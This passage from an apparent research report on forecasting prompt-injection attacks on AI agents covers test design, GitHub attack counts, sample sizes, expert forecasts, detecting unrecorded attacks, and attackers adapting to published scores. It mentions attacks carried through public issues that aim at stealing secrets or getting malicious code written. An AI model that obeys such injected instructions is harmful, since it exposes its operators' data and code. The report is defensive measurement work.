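By comparison, 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The models differ, and so do the conditions, since competitors could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack. A compliance rate applies only to the task tested and to attackers with the same amount of information.

### Testing the forecast

As with EPSS, the test must use attacks that happened after the training data ends. The GitHub record of new issues and pull requests is complete for June to September 2026, so a small test is already possible.

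In June there were 15 attacks in 18.9 million items. A forecaster who applied that rate to the 76.2 million items of the next three months would have predicted about 60 attacks, but there were only 17. Counting campaigns works better. June had five campaigns, which implies about 20 for the next three months, and there were 14. Some of that accuracy was luck, because a count of five is compatible with forecasts from about 7 to 47.

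The same months can test simple rules about where attacks will happen. A watch list of repositories already attacked on an earlier day, which had 23 entries at the start of July, would have covered five of the 17 attacks (29%). Watching every repository of the three big AI companies attacked by the end of June (Microsoft, Google and OpenAI) would have covered nine, or ten if GitHub counts as part of Microsoft, but would have meant watching many more repositories. A statistical model is worth having only if it does better than these rules for the same effort.

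Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues excluded CVEs in their training data from their test set. The equivalent for agents is to exclude whole repositories, but that would leave out earlier attacks on the same repository, which are a legitimate warning sign that defenders would want to use. It therefore makes sense to report separate results for known and new targets.

Each feature also needs a date. Nakibly and Babo's star counts are from November 2026, so a model that used them to predict an attack in March of that year would be relying on data collected after the attack.

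The forecast should also beat two baselines. One gives every agent in a unit the base rate, and the Brier skill score measures the improvement over it. The other is CVSS, and although most agent flaws have no CVSS score, a tester could use ratings from similar CVEs, as *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* does. But attacks through a public issue work remotely and need no special access, so nearly all of them would get the same rating for ease of attack, and CVSS would probably give most agents the same score.

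The biggest obstacle is the number of cases. To estimate a rate *p* with a standard error *s*, a tester needs about this many independent cases:

cases = p(1 − p) / s²

Estimating an attack rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points requires 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.003², or 1,100 cases. About 11 of them would be attacks, and the 95% interval would still run from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. That is the number for a single group, and checking calibration at five levels of risk would need several times as many.

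If a case is one agent observed for one month, 92 agents could supply 1,100 cases in a year. But cases from the same agent resemble each other, and one campaign can hit many agents. If the cases came in groups of 12 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the tester would need 2.1 times as many (1 + 11 × 0.1), or about 2,300.

Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues had 295 positive cases in their test set. GitHub had 19 campaigns in the four months of complete data. Collecting 295 at that pace would take more than five years, and most of the models involved would be obsolete by then. A forecast for agents therefore needs data from several channels, and at first it can offer only wide intervals for broad groups.

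### What expert forecasts can add

When data are scarce, forecasters can ask experts for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them, and then estimate again. The organisers combine the second-round estimates. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Experienced forecasters join the discussion to question the experts' reasoning.

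*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a study that used such a process. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This suggests asking experts about the later stages of the agent forecast, such as the chance that compliance causes harm, and using counts rather than expert estimates for the number of attempts. But experts who agree can still be wrong. One expert in the study gave the same estimate for every benchmark task tied to a given risk factor, however hard the task, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge.

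Forecasts about cybersecurity in general have a mixed record. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) reports on 43 questions that ran on the forecasting site Metaculus. Of the 31 yes-or-no questions that resolved, 30 resolved to "no". The crowd was on the right side of 50% for 28 of the 31, two fewer than it would have got right by always answering "no".

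The tournament's scores support the same conclusion. Always forecasting 50% would score 0, and perfect forecasts would score 1. The crowd's median forecast averaged 0.43, and a version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records averaged 0.64. Forecasting 10% on each of the 31 questions would have scored about 0.75, though the comparison is approximate because the published averages include one more question and cover each question's whole lifetime. Brooks and colleagues recommend asking fewer questions about rare, dramatic events and more about quantities. Six of their questions had no clear answer, several because a company had stopped publishing the statistic needed to settle them.

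Few forecasts about AI and security have been scored. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 people forecast whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. The crowd's final probability was 4%, and no such disruption happened. We can't tell from one question whether 4% was well calibrated. The initiative has since closed, but its archive still has 298 scored questions.

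*ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025), an informal poll, is the closest thing to a forecast about agent flaws. It asked roughly 22 researchers for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. The two most popular answers, each with about a dozen supporters, were malicious code written by a coding agent and data theft. Hardly anyone gave a number. One participant guessed less than $10 million in damage, and another predicted that no injection in the wild would make the news in two major publications. No one seems to have published scores for the answers. In the GitHub data, most of it from 2026, theft of secrets was the most common aim. The clearest request for malicious code was for a backdoor in a small Discord game bot.

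Forecasts from broader panels have not yet resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The actual total will provide little information about agents because it covers all kinds of online fraud.

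A panel on agent flaws could reasonably include both subject experts and proven forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions.

Language models are a cheaper source of estimates, but so far they have done worse than EPSS. Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* compared the two on 50,000 CVEs, asking models for the probability that each would be exploited within 30 days. The models' scores clustered at certain values and were too high overall. Empirical Security sells a competing product, but the overestimates are plausible, since a description of a flaw makes it sound dangerous and most flaws are never attacked.

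A good forecasting question needs a public source, a fixed date and an answer that isn't almost certainly "no". The Metaculus question *How many known vulnerabilities will the U.S. Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Security Agency*, about new KEV entries in July 2026, meets all three requirements. Its 131 forecasters gave a 31% probability to the most popular range, 18 to 22 additions. Forecasters could similarly predict how many attacks on issue-sorting agents a published tool will find among next month's GitHub issues, with the tool's version and the review rules fixed in advance.

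### Attacks that nobody reports

Most attacks on agents may never be recorded. EPSS has the same problem, so it forecasts recorded attempts. An agent forecast can do the same and also estimate how many attacks go unrecorded.

A forecaster can estimate how many attacks the recorder misses by planting harmless test texts, with the channel owner's permission, and counting how many it finds. If it finds 60% of them, the forecaster divides the attack count by 0.6. The forecaster can also run two independent detectors. Suppose one finds 40 attacks, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second detector found half of the first one's attacks, so its 30 are probably about half of all attacks, which makes the total about 60.

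Both methods fail if an entire class of attack goes undetected. Two detectors that look only for hidden text will agree but miss every instruction in visible text. The total of 60 is then too low, and the error can't be detected from the counts. For private channels, the best remedy is to have agent operators search their logs on a fixed schedule, whether or not they suspect an attack.

### Models that change

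An agent's compliance rate can be out of date within weeks. Jacobs and colleagues expected the first version of EPSS to lose accuracy without retraining, even though it forecasts exploitation of ordinary software, which changes more slowly than language models.

The staged design confines much of this problem to one term. When a vendor changes the model, the forecaster can replay known attacks against the new one before release and leave the estimate of attempts unchanged. Old attacks make a new model look safer than it is, so the test set also needs fresh ones. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly competitions that would supply them.

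Attack rates change as well. The gamma-Poisson model can allow for this by shrinking its old evidence each month before adding the new count:

a → 0.9a + k and b → 0.9b + n

With a factor of 0.9, evidence loses half its weight in about six and a half months. A smaller factor makes the estimates respond faster to new evidence but also fluctuate more. Whatever the factor, the estimates won't reflect a sudden change, such as a criminal group automating its attacks, until the first attempts arrive.

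### Attackers who respond to the scores

Publishing a forecast can change what it predicts. As the builders of EPSS warned, attackers may switch to targets with low scores.

*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) tests patching rules in a simulated game with eight flaws and eight time periods. Defenders commit to a rule for spending a limited patching budget, and the attacker sees the rule before choosing which exploits to develop. Based on past attacks, patching by predicted probability of exploitation was expected to do better than patching by potential damage, by 2.6% of the original losses. Once the attacker could respond, it did worse by 11.9%.

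The predictions also got worse when defenders used them to decide what to patch. Concordance, the chance that the predictor ranks a flaw the attacker chooses above one he doesn't, was 0.653 when defenders patched by potential damage and 0.568 when they patched by the predictions. A coin toss would score 0.5. Retraining on only the latest round made losses swing up and down from round to round. Pooling several rounds reduced the swings, but patching by the retrained predictions still beat patching by potential damage only when exploits were expensive enough that the attacker developed few of them.

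Jiang and colleagues stress that their costs are synthetic, so the game shows only that such a reversal is possible. Attackers could respond faster with agents than with servers because a new injection is so easy to write. But the people who copy the same few templates across the web show little sign of following defenders' research.

The best reply in the game was to multiply the predicted probability by the potential damage. This kept a gain of 1.1% even after the attacker responded, because it left fewer valuable targets unprotected. An agent with access to a company's passwords should therefore get strong protection even if its predicted probability of being exploited is low.

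A publisher could also release scores for each type of agent and channel, and give the scores for individual deployments only to their owners. Attackers would then learn less about which targets are poorly defended. But outsiders couldn't check the individual scores, so the publisher would have to release calibration results for them, grouped so that no deployment is identifiable.
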